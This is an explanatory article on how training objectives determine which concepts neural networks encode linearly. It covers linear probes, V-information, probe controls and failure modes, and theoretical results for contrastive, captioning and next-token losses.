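# Which Concepts Training Objectives Make Explicit in Neural Networks and Which They Leave Implicit

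## What does it mean for a network to encode a concept explicitly?

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers called activations. Each layer computes new lists from the ones before. Lists from the same layer have the same length, so we can treat each as a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions mean. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well on some task, and any information the activations carry about dogs, sofas or which of the two is on the left is a by-product of that process.

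Some of these by-products are easy to read from a single vector, while others are hard to recover or absent. Which concepts fall into each group is an empirical question, but the answer depends heavily on how one defines "present", and researchers have used several definitions.

A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into activations. It usually divides the image into a grid of small squares and computes one vector, called a patch feature, for each square. (A language model similarly computes one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.) Many applications need a single vector for the whole image, and combining the patch features into one is called pooling. The model can take a plain average, take a weighted average using weights it computes itself (attention), or use a special summary token that gathers information from the patches as it passes through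 the layers.

Three training objectives are the most common in the literature on vision and language. A contrastive objective trains a network to score matched image-caption pairs above mismatched ones. A captioning objective trains it to predict a caption's words from the image. Next-token prediction, the basis of language models, trains it to predict each piece of a text from the text before it.

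Researchers usually test whether a vector carries a concept by fitting a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its activations on inputs with known labels, and fit a linear classifier or regressor that predicts the label from the activation. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation *a* plus a constant, *w*·*a* + *b*. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score rises as the activation moves along it. Researchers use linear functions because a single unit in the next layer also computes a weighted sum, so if a linear probe can read a concept, the rest of the network can access it in roughly one step.

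A concept is *explicit* when a linear function of one activation vector (a pooled vector, or the vector at one token) recovers it and the same function works on new inputs. It is *implicit* when recovering it requires a nonlinear function or the arrangement of several vectors. It is *absent* when no function can recover it. These terms apply to a specific point in a network, so the same concept can be implicit in the pixels, explicit ten layers later and absent from the final pooled vector.

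### A dog and a sofa

Suppose an image has two patches, left and right, and the encoder gives a patch the vector (1, 0) if it shows a dog and (0, 1) if it shows a sofa. We can combine the two patch vectors into one by averaging or concatenating them.

| Left, right | Average | Concatenation | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, sofa | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | no |
| sofa, dog | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | no |
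| dog, dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | yes |
| sofa, sofa | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | yes |

Averaging the patch vectors preserves whether the image contains a dog but loses which side the dog is on. The first coordinate of the average is above zero exactly when at least one patch contains a dog, so a linear probe can detect its presence. But "dog, sofa" and "sofa, dog" both average to (0.5, 0.5), so no probe can tell them apart. Concatenating the vectors preserves both presence and order, since the first coordinate is then 1 only if the left patch contains a dog. Left/right position is therefore absent from the average and implicit in the patch features, where a probe has to know which vector came from which side.

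The concatenation fully determines whether the two objects match, but no linear probe can read the answer from it. Suppose a probe has weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ and constant *b*. Its scores on the two matching pairs add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + 2*b*, and so do its scores on the two mixed pairs. A working probe would need to score both matching pairs above zero and both mixed pairs below zero. That would make the first sum positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. Such labels are called XOR labels, after the logical "exclusive or", because the answer depends on whether two facts agree, and neither fact alone helps predict it.

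A simple nonlinear function can recover whether a pair matches. Squaring the difference between the average's two coordinates gives 1 for matching pairs and 0 for mixed ones. The average, a vector of two numbers, therefore encodes presence explicitly, matching implicitly, and order not at all.

The example depends on patch vectors that hold only content, whereas real encoders add position information to each patch and let patches exchange information. If the vectors had separate coordinates for "dog on the left" and "dog on the right", the average would preserve the order. Pooling destroys a relation only where earlier layers have not encoded the relation in the individual vectors, and training determines whether they do.

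### Information relative to a reader

Shannon's information theory does not distinguish between explicit and implicit encoding. If the four arrangements in the table are equally likely, the average carries one full bit about whether the objects match, and the mutual information is the same however hard that bit is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring information relative to a family of permitted readers, which they write V. Let *X* be the activation and *Y* the concept. Each reader *f* in the family takes in *x* and puts out a probability for every value of *Y*. The remaining uncertainty is the log loss of the best reader in the family,

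$$H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[x](y)],$$

and the V-information is the improvement over the best that the same family can do blind:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|X).$$

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, it equals R², the share of variance explained, up to a scale factor.

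In the toy example, let V be the linear classifiers. The V-information about matching is then zero bits, whether the classifier receives the average or the concatenation. Adding the squared difference as one more coordinate raises it to one bit, because the computation puts information that was already present into a form a linear classifier can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which contain full Shannon information about the enemy's plans but are useless in practice until someone decrypts them. Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase V-information, which is why it makes sense to say that a deep layer contains more information about "dog" than the pixels do.

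In formal terms, a concept is explicit if it has high V-information for linear readers of one vector, implicit if its V-information is high only for a richer family of readers or for readers of more vectors, and absent if its V-information is zero for every family. For families of limited complexity, the error in estimating V-information typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while Shannon information is notoriously hard to estimate in high dimensions. V-information is defined for one fixed distribution of inputs, so it doesn't show whether a reader fitted on photographs would work on drawings. It also measures what a reader could extract, even if the network never extracts it.

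### The linear representation hypothesis

The practice of probing with linear functions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The intuition goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", but the hypothesis became popular only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

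The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak form, that some features are directions, is true but close to unfalsifiable, as Lee and colleagues complain, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as one the hypothesis doesn't cover. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether it concerns the *formation* of a representation (the concept becomes linearly readable) or its *use* (later computation depends on it).

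Whether a probe finds a concept can depend on how the concept is labelled. In one example from the survey, researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello, then probed its activations for whether each stone was black or white. Linear probes were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the labels instead separated the current player's stones from the opponent's, linear probes reached 99 percent in the middle of the network. A stone's colour is an XOR of whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is white, and linear probes fail to read this kind of label. A researcher who had tried only colours might therefore have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

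*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a finer distinction within formation, between storing features linearly, as a sum of directions, and being able to recover them with a linear reader. A network can store features linearly without a linear reader being able to recover them when a great many features share a limited number of neurons. However, the paper proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when both conditions hold.

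### Four tests that people run together

In papers, the claim that a network "encodes" a concept may rest on any of four experimental results: a linear probe succeeds, the same direction works in new contexts, the model's native readout (its own way of reading its activations) reaches the concept, or changing the activation along the direction changes the output. Explicit encoding, as defined above, requires only the first two.

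*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red items and then has to do so on blue ones. For each color, subtracting the mean activation for circles from the mean for squares gives a direction, and the angle between the two directions determines whether the probe transfers. If they point the same way, the probe works on blue items. If they are at right angles, it is useless there, and if they point in opposite ways, it gets the shapes backwards. The probe can be highly accurate on red items in all three cases.

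Probes fitted to a trained network can keep some of their accuracy when the visual style changes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted probes in one style and tested them in another, using averaged patch features from DINOv3, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. The predicted positions of the animals still had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true positions, compared with zero or below for the same network with random weights. The probes' direction held up better than their precision. Even after rescaling to the new style, they explained only 16 percent of the variance when transferred one way between the styles and 31 percent the other way, compared with 1 and 2 percent for random weights. Other directions do not transfer between kinds of image at all.

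The native readout depends on the type of model. For a contrastive model, it is the similarity between an image vector and a caption vector; for a language model, it is the generated answer. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used both this test and the probe test to study binding, or linking each attribute to the right object, in CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive image-text model. When choosing between the correct caption for a two-object scene and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 0.50. Linear probes on the image vectors alone identified the attribute of a given object with 0.95 to 0.99 accuracy, on object-attribute pairings that were not in their training data. Applying a single linear transformation to the caption vectors then improved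 the matching considerably. The image vectors therefore already encoded binding explicitly, but the original similarity score barely reflected it.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found something similar in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's activations carry information about which of two things causes the other, in cases where its yes/no answers do not express it. A probe fitted on one dataset scored 0.84 and 0.91 on two versions of the task in another dataset.

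Intervention, which tests whether changing activations changes the output, can disagree with probing in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took vision models fine-tuned to count objects and transplanted activations from one image into the processing of another. In the middle layers, transplanting the vectors at the objects strongly changed the model's count, though probes could barely read a count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object vectors, but transplanting them had no effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested whether the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B reveal which of two kinds of puzzle the prompt contains. The direction with a very strong effect on the output separated the puzzles with an accuracy of only 0.54, while directions drawn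 at random averaged 0.825. The wording of the two puzzles differs so much that nearly any direction can separate them, so an accuracy of 0.825 is not evidence that a particular direction encodes the kind of puzzle.

### How a probe misleads

That last number points to the general trouble with probe accuracy, which is that it needs something to stand next to.

A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, with a control task in which each word is assigned a random tag and keeps it in every context. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising words, because the tags don't depend on grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. On activations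 from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The probe with a hidden layer was therefore only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it memorised much more.

Accuracy on a control task, however, depends on the model as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a language model with random weights, control accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing two layers.

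Correlated concepts are a harder problem, because even a simple probe can detect a correlated concept instead of the intended one. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use the example of ripe apples. If ripeness is tested with a variety whose ripe apples are red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Testing with a variety that can be green when ripe separates the two. The equivalent in probing is to use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the concept, along with test contexts in which the usual cues no longer hold. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared concept probes in vision models with probes deliberately trained on features that were only correlated with the concept, and found that the ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations.

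Koishigarina and colleagues dealt with a shortcut of this kind in an existing dataset, where objects on the left tended to have certain attributes and objects on the right others. They built a version with the positions shuffled, and the image probes still reached 0.95. They also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes for binding reached 0.66 on those encoders' image vectors and 0.85 on their text vectors. The sensible baseline for CLIP's near-perfect text scores is therefore closer to 0.85 than to the 0.12 of blind guessing, which makes those scores weaker evidence of binding than they appear. The image score of 0.95 is further above its baseline of 0.66.

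Researchers traditionally test whether a model uses a concept by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this usually fails to remove the concept. Suppose a network stores the same binary fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy without loss, and whether the model gets worse depends only on which copy it was using. Small sequence models showed this pattern. On a bracket-counting task, one model lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, but a refitted probe was still perfect. The better procedure removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions.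 It showed that two pretrained models relied heavily on representations that had seemed unused. Removing them made the models lose 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy, compared with under 3 percent for the random controls. Even this procedure removes only information that linear probes can detect.

Steering is the complementary experiment. Instead of deleting the direction, one adds to it and checks that the output moves as predicted. It exposes a failure that ordinary testing can miss altogether, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found with the simplest probe there is, least-squares regression. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that the probe puts on each is

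$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the concept, σ² is how much the activations vary along it, *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Plain least squares has λ = 0. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then gets an enormous weight from the slightest accidental covariance, and the probe ends up pointing where the network has almost nothing going on. With λ above zero (ridge regression) the denominator can't collapse.

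Emneby and colleagues tried this on the birth years of famous people in the language model Llama-2-7B. The plain probe fitted the years best, but copying one person's value along its direction into the processing of another left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe fitted the years worse but cut the error to 7.1. Testing on held-out names would have revealed the plain probe's weakness here. In a toy model, however, the plain probe outperformed the ridge probe tenfold even on held-out data, yet intervening along its direction had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by its effect on interventions, which seems right, though they tested only one large model and an error of 7.1 is still substantial. Steering can also give false positives. Jiang points to earlier work in which an intervention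 produced the expected output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had this argument about brains earlier. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to tell what a person is looking at, and many of them define "explicit" much as above, to mean that a linear combination of neural activity can read out the information. They often take the ability to decode information from a pattern of activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference the *decoder's dictum* and argued that it is false.

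The decoder's dictum is appealing because a linear classifier seems a fair stand-in for a downstream neuron, so information that the classifier can read should be available to the neuron too. Ritchie and colleagues accept that neurons could perform this kind of computation, but they object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" and use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, classifiers decode the direction of visual motion from brain scans more accurately in the primary visual cortex than in V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion (86 versus 65 percent in one study). Higher accuracy is therefore not enough to support the dictum, and they argue that a correlation with behaviour isn't either, since a region may hold information in a form that other regions must first convert. They think a psychological model would help if it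 predicted behaviour from the geometry of the activity, for instance slower responses to stimuli whose activity lies nearer the classifier's boundary.

The neuroscientists' objection applies only partly to artificial networks. A probe on an artificial network will also use any information that helps it predict the label, as the least-squares probe on birth years does. But some of the neuroscientists' difficulties come from their instruments. A brain scan combines the activity of many thousands of cells into each reading, while a researcher with a neural network has every activation exactly and can alter any of them and rerun the model. Held-out contexts and minimal pairs provide much of the evidence needed to show what the probe reads, and removal and steering provide evidence about whether the network uses it. After these tests, the inference no longer rests on decoding alone, so the objection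 is much weaker.

On its own, a successful probe with good controls supports only the claim that the concept is linearly available at that place in the network. "Explicit" means no more than that here, but availability matters because it determines what a later layer or an added classifier could easily pick up. If the probe reads a pooled vector that the researcher computed by averaging, and the network never computes that average, then the probe has shown that the concept is available to the researcher but not that it is available to the network.

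Pohl and colleagues draw a distinction that none of the four tests covers, between *sensitivity*, how much of the concept one can infer from the response, and *specificity*, how much of the response's variation the concept explains. A probe measures only sensitivity. For example, the response along a direction might rise reliably for dogs but also for wolves, fur coats and the word "kennel", and a probe tested only on dogs and sofas would still score perfectly.

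Failure to decode a concept is even weaker evidence. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of monkeys in which electrodes found cells strongly tuned to face identity, but classifiers could not recover identity at all from scans of the same region. The scans alone would have wrongly suggested that the region did not encode identity, and the Othello probes for black and white would have led to the same mistake. A failed linear probe shows only that a linear decoder could not recover the concept, as the probe defined it, from that layer. The dog and sofa example is unusual because the two scenes produce exactly the same average, so no decoder could tell them apart from that average.

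## Why would a training objective make one concept explicit and leave another implicit?

One possible reason a network encodes "dog" but not "dog on the left" is that encoding "dog" lowers the loss, the quantity that training reduces, more than also encoding the position does. How much the loss falls when a network encodes left and right differs greatly between the three objectives, even though their formulas look similar.

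### The three losses

A contrastive model has an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*, each of which outputs one vector of length 1 per input. Training takes a batch of *K* images *x*₁ … *x*_K with their captions *t*₁ … *t*_K. The score of image *i* with caption *j* is the dot product of their vectors divided by a small positive number τ, the temperature. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, write out the loss for CLIP, whose term for image *i* is

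$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. CLIP adds a second loss of the same form for matching each caption to its image.

A captioning model takes in an image *x* and predicts the words *y*₁ … *y*_T of its caption one at a time. Its loss is

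$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

Next-token prediction uses the same sum without the image. As for where the probabilities come from, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give the general form for language models:

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{e^{f(c)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(c)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *f*(*c*) is the activation vector at the last layer, *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the token *y*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Captioning models usually end in the same kind of layer, with the image included in *c*.

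All three losses therefore turn dot products into probabilities in the same way, but they differ in which alternatives they compare with the correct answer. The contrastive loss compares the correct caption with whichever other captions happen to be in the batch. The other two objectives compare the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary, so they compare "left" with "right" whenever "left" is the correct token.

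### What left and right are worth in a batch of four

Suppose an image shows a dog to the left of a sofa, and the other three captions in its batch describe a harbour, a birthday cake and a tennis match. A model that recognises dogs and sofas but not their positions might give the correct caption a score of 10 and the others 0. Its loss is log(1 + 3*e*⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00014 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Now suppose a mirrored copy of the image replaces the tennis match, with a caption that puts the dog on the right.

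| Situation | Scores or probabilities | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, unrelated captions, side ignored | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00014 |
| Contrastive, twin in the batch, side ignored | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.693 |
| Contrastive, twin in the batch, side partly encoded | 10, 5, 0, 0 | 0.0068 |
| Captioner at the word "left", side ignored | ½ "left", ½ "right" | 0.693 |

Without the twin, encoding the side could save at most 0.00014 nats. With the twin it saves nearly log 2, or 0.693. The captioner saves the same 0.693 whenever the caption mentions the side and both words are equally likely beforehand. (If the preceding words already made "left" 90 percent likely, the average saving would be only 0.325.)

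The effect on each loss therefore depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose one image in ten thousand appears alongside its twin, and one caption in a hundred mentions the side. These rates are invented, although real captions rarely mention spatial relations. Ignoring the side then adds 0.00007 nats per image to the contrastive model's average loss and 0.0069 nats per caption to the captioner's, about a hundred times as much.

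The two objectives also differ in the kind of encoding they favour. The gap between the twins' scores for one image is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*t*_left) − *g*(*t*_right))/τ, which is a linear probe on the image vector. A contrastive model that separates twins must therefore make the side linearly readable from its single image vector, at least for that pair of captions. A captioner whose decoder has access to the patch features doesn't have this constraint. It can get the word right every time even if the side is only implicit in the patches and absent from any average of them. Captioning therefore provides a common incentive to encode the side, which an implicit encoding can satisfy, while the rarer contrastive incentive directly favours an explicit encoding.

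Researchers had noticed the contrastive half of this before anyone worked out the size of the incentive. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) points out that a bag-of-words representation, which records the words of a caption but not their arrangement, is enough to retrieve the right image from a batch, because captions are typically long and detailed. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, turned the observation into a theorem. Lo compares any scoring function *S* with a blinded version S̄, which gives every caption the average score of all captions made of the same words. "A dog left of a sofa" and "a sofa left of a dog" then score the same. With one wrong caption per example, the blinded version's extra loss obeys

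$$L(\bar S) - L(S) \le (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}.$$

Here π is the share of examples in which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and π_impl is the chance that a random wrong caption happens to use the same words. Δ is the margin by which right captions outscore captions made of different words, and *R* is the largest difference in score between captions made of the same words. When Δ is large, the last term is negligible, leaving the log 2 from the table multiplied by the rate of twins. At one twin in a thousand, the total reward for word arrangement is at most 0.0007 nats. Larger batches are more likely to contain a twin, but the chance starts out very low.

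Getting the arrangement exactly backwards also raises the loss only slightly. The increase is about π times the average margin between a caption and its swap, or 0.005 nats at the same rate and a margin of 5. This may be why some models score below chance on swapped captions.

Lo's results are mostly evidence against blaming the architecture instead of the objective, even though a single dot product looks like a crude way to compare scenes. For scenes with *k* object-attribute pairs, vectors with as few as 2*k* dimensions can meet all the requirements for matching and binding. Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 deployed models. A text encoder that keeps paraphrases close together can only push swapped captions so far apart, and all 18 models reached only 25 to 35 percent of that limit, so they could have separated the captions much further. Architecture does impose a limit on deeply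 nested descriptions, though not on simple ones like "a dog left of a sofa", at least for encoders that build a vector by repeatedly merging the vectors of the parts.

### Optimal encoders that leave a feature out

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied contrastive training on images alone, where a matched pair is two altered copies of one picture. It proved that, in an idealised setting, for any given feature there is one encoder that keeps the feature and another that suppresses it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. In this setting, the loss gives not even a small incentive to prefer the encoder that keeps the feature, so more training would not necessarily produce it.

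The proof assumes that several independent features generate each image, and that each feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere with the same dimension as the encoder's output. Altered copies of an image share its features and never coincide with copies of another image. As the number of mismatched images grows without limit, the loss (minus a constant) becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau},$$

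where *x* and *x*⁺ are copies of the same image and *x*⁻ comes from a random one. The first term is zero if both copies land on the same point. The second is lowest when the outputs spread evenly over the sphere, by an earlier theorem of Wang and Isola.

An encoder that outputs only feature *k* is optimal. Both copies share feature *k*, so the first term is zero, and feature *k* is spread evenly, so the second is at its minimum. The same is true for every other feature, so an encoder that outputs only colour is optimal, and so is one that suppresses colour by outputting only some other feature.

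The proposition does not directly cover left versus right, because a feature with only two values cannot fill a sphere. Its result about suppressing features still applies, since an encoder that outputs some other, richer feature is still optimal, and its output contains no information about left versus right. The assumptions also guarantee that two images almost never have the same value of the richer feature.

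Robinson and colleagues' second result is that the obvious remedy, filling the batch with difficult comparisons, can suppress other features. If all the images in a comparison share a feature, every optimal encoder for those comparisons suppresses it. A batch containing only dogs and sofas in different arrangements would train the encoder to represent the arrangement and no longer reward it for representing "dog". The experiments showed the same trade-off on synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Easy comparisons produced encoders that represented colour well but shape and texture badly, while harder ones improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Across 33 encoders, those with lower contrastive loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture.

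*Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) measured how bad suppression can get by fitting linear probes to encoders trained with two standard contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. One dataset was the coloured shapes, and the other added a handwritten digit to a small photograph as an extra colour channel. Chance accuracy is 0.10 in every case.

| Probed feature | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
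|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Texture | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shape | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digit | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Object in the photograph | 0.10 | 0.77 |

A linear probe could not recover information about the photograph from SimCLR's encoder, but MoCo-v2 kept most of that information, even though its loss belongs to the same family. This would be expected if details of training, rather than the objective, determine whether the information is kept. It is therefore risky to conclude from one model that contrastive training discards a particular kind of information.

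Chen and colleagues extended the argument to captioned images. They proved that a text encoder that cannot detect when words are swapped can reach the same optimum as one that can. But Lo finds that an encoder with unlimited capacity does slightly better if it encodes which words belong together. The two analyses make different simplifying assumptions about training, and in practice they disagree about whether the incentive to encode this is zero or close to zero.

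Another theorem by Chen and colleagues implies that, at the optimum, the image vector contains only what the image and caption share, so training removes anything that captions never mention. Real models do not remove information this completely. Koishigarina and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover which object has which attribute from CLIP's image vectors, although the objective gives almost no incentive to encode this. A weak incentive to encode a concept is a poor predictor of whether traces of it survive, but a better predictor of whether the image-text score responds to it.

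### Equally well learned, unequally represented

In the suppression cases, the network never needed the neglected feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, made both features necessary by training networks to output two at once. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, a longer version of the XOR labels that linear probes fail on. A small four-layer network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on held-out data.

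Lampinen and colleagues then predicted the last hidden layer's activations from each feature's value and recorded the share of variance explained. This is the reverse of probing, and it measures what Pohl and colleagues call specificity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports shares of over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

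Both features are explicit in this layer, because the output units are linear functions of its activations. Steering confirmed that the network used both directions. Adding the difference between "present" and "absent" activations for one feature flipped the network's answer for that feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a much smaller change. So the bias is in how strongly the layer represents each feature. This matters for anyone who studies activations with a method that favours large variance, because a plot of the two main directions of variation made the network appear to compute only the easy feature.

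Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to perfection before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also build a hard feature such as XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. These leave different patterns in the activations, and a regression on the final answer misses most of them. Counting every pattern of the four relevant digits did not close the gap when the network learned both features together, but it did when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases it slightly reversed the gap.

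A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains, independently of its difficulty. In an experiment with two easy and two hard features, one of each pair was present in half the examples and the other in a tenth. At each level of difficulty, the rarer feature explained less variance. The network computed all four features perfectly, so this difference did not show in its behaviour.

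The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the hard feature was improving. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a cooperative pressure but offer no mechanism for it. The bias towards easy features also has exceptions. Residual networks, a common type of vision model, gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was the easiest feature to learn, and this preference reversed in a task with three objects per image and two-way labels. A popular optimiser combined with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) produced a slight bias towards hard features. The bias towards simple properties over relations was more consistent. In the three-object images, both kinds of vision model gave more variance to the properties of one object than to whether two objects matched, though the difference had mostly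 faded by the last hidden layer. This is the nearest of these experiments to the example of the dog and the sofa, and it suggests that relations start at a disadvantage even when the objective requires them.

### Why next-token training favours directions

None of this explains why features should be *directions* in the first place. For language models, much of the answer lies in the output layer. From the formula for *p*(*y*|*c*), the log-odds between two tokens are

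$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid c)}{p(\text{queen}\mid c)} = f(c)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big),$$

which is a linear function of the last activation. If a concept decides which of two tokens comes next, a model that predicts them well has made it linearly readable at that layer, however tangled it was before.

This gives one direction per pair of tokens, but not yet a single direction for male versus female that also works for "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) supplies that step with a simplified model of language, in which yes/no concepts determine each next token. The context settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it refers to a man or a woman.

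Their first argument covers contexts that do not determine whether the word is male or female. Suppose that in every such context *c*, the odds of "king" over "queen" equal the odds of "man" over "woman". Then *f*(*c*) has the same dot product with *g*(king) − *g*(queen) as with *g*(man) − *g*(woman). The two differences must therefore agree in all the directions spanned by these vectors *f*(*c*). The equal-odds condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for real text.

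The second argument covers contexts that settle the concept, and it relies on gradient descent. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be practically zero. Finite vectors can bring that probability close to zero but never to it, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two token vectors. Many directions would separate the two groups of contexts, but gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the one that separates them by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the difference for every male/female pair ends up along it. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains that researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the objective and the algorithm, without any added penalty.

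Jiang and colleagues proved this for one concept at a time with the context vectors held fixed, then for both sets of vectors trained together from a special starting point. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's directions was at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In LLaMA-2-7B, matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones but much less closely than in the simulations.

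Marconato and colleagues add that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have a given linear property or none do. On that view, linearity results from what the model predicts, and architecture matters little. But their result covers only the part of the activation that affects the output.

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues have a similar restriction. Lee and colleagues point out that these theorems apply only to the last layer, although papers often cite them to justify probing the middle ones. Steering and probing for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and the output-layer argument gives no reason to expect this.

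*How are linear representations learned?* fills part of the gap. For a two-layer linear network, the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts ends up at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Each ν measures the strength of the XOR of concept and context relative to the concept itself, with ν*ₓ* for the inputs and ν*ᵧ* for the training targets. If either is zero, the directions align perfectly, but if both are 0.25, the cosine is only 0.6, so the degree of linearity depends on the data. Handmade labels can make ν*ᵧ* zero, but it can be substantial for next-token targets because they are samples from a distribution. In deeper linear networks, the alignment changes steadily from layer to layer, and it improves with depth when the targets are cleaner than the inputs.

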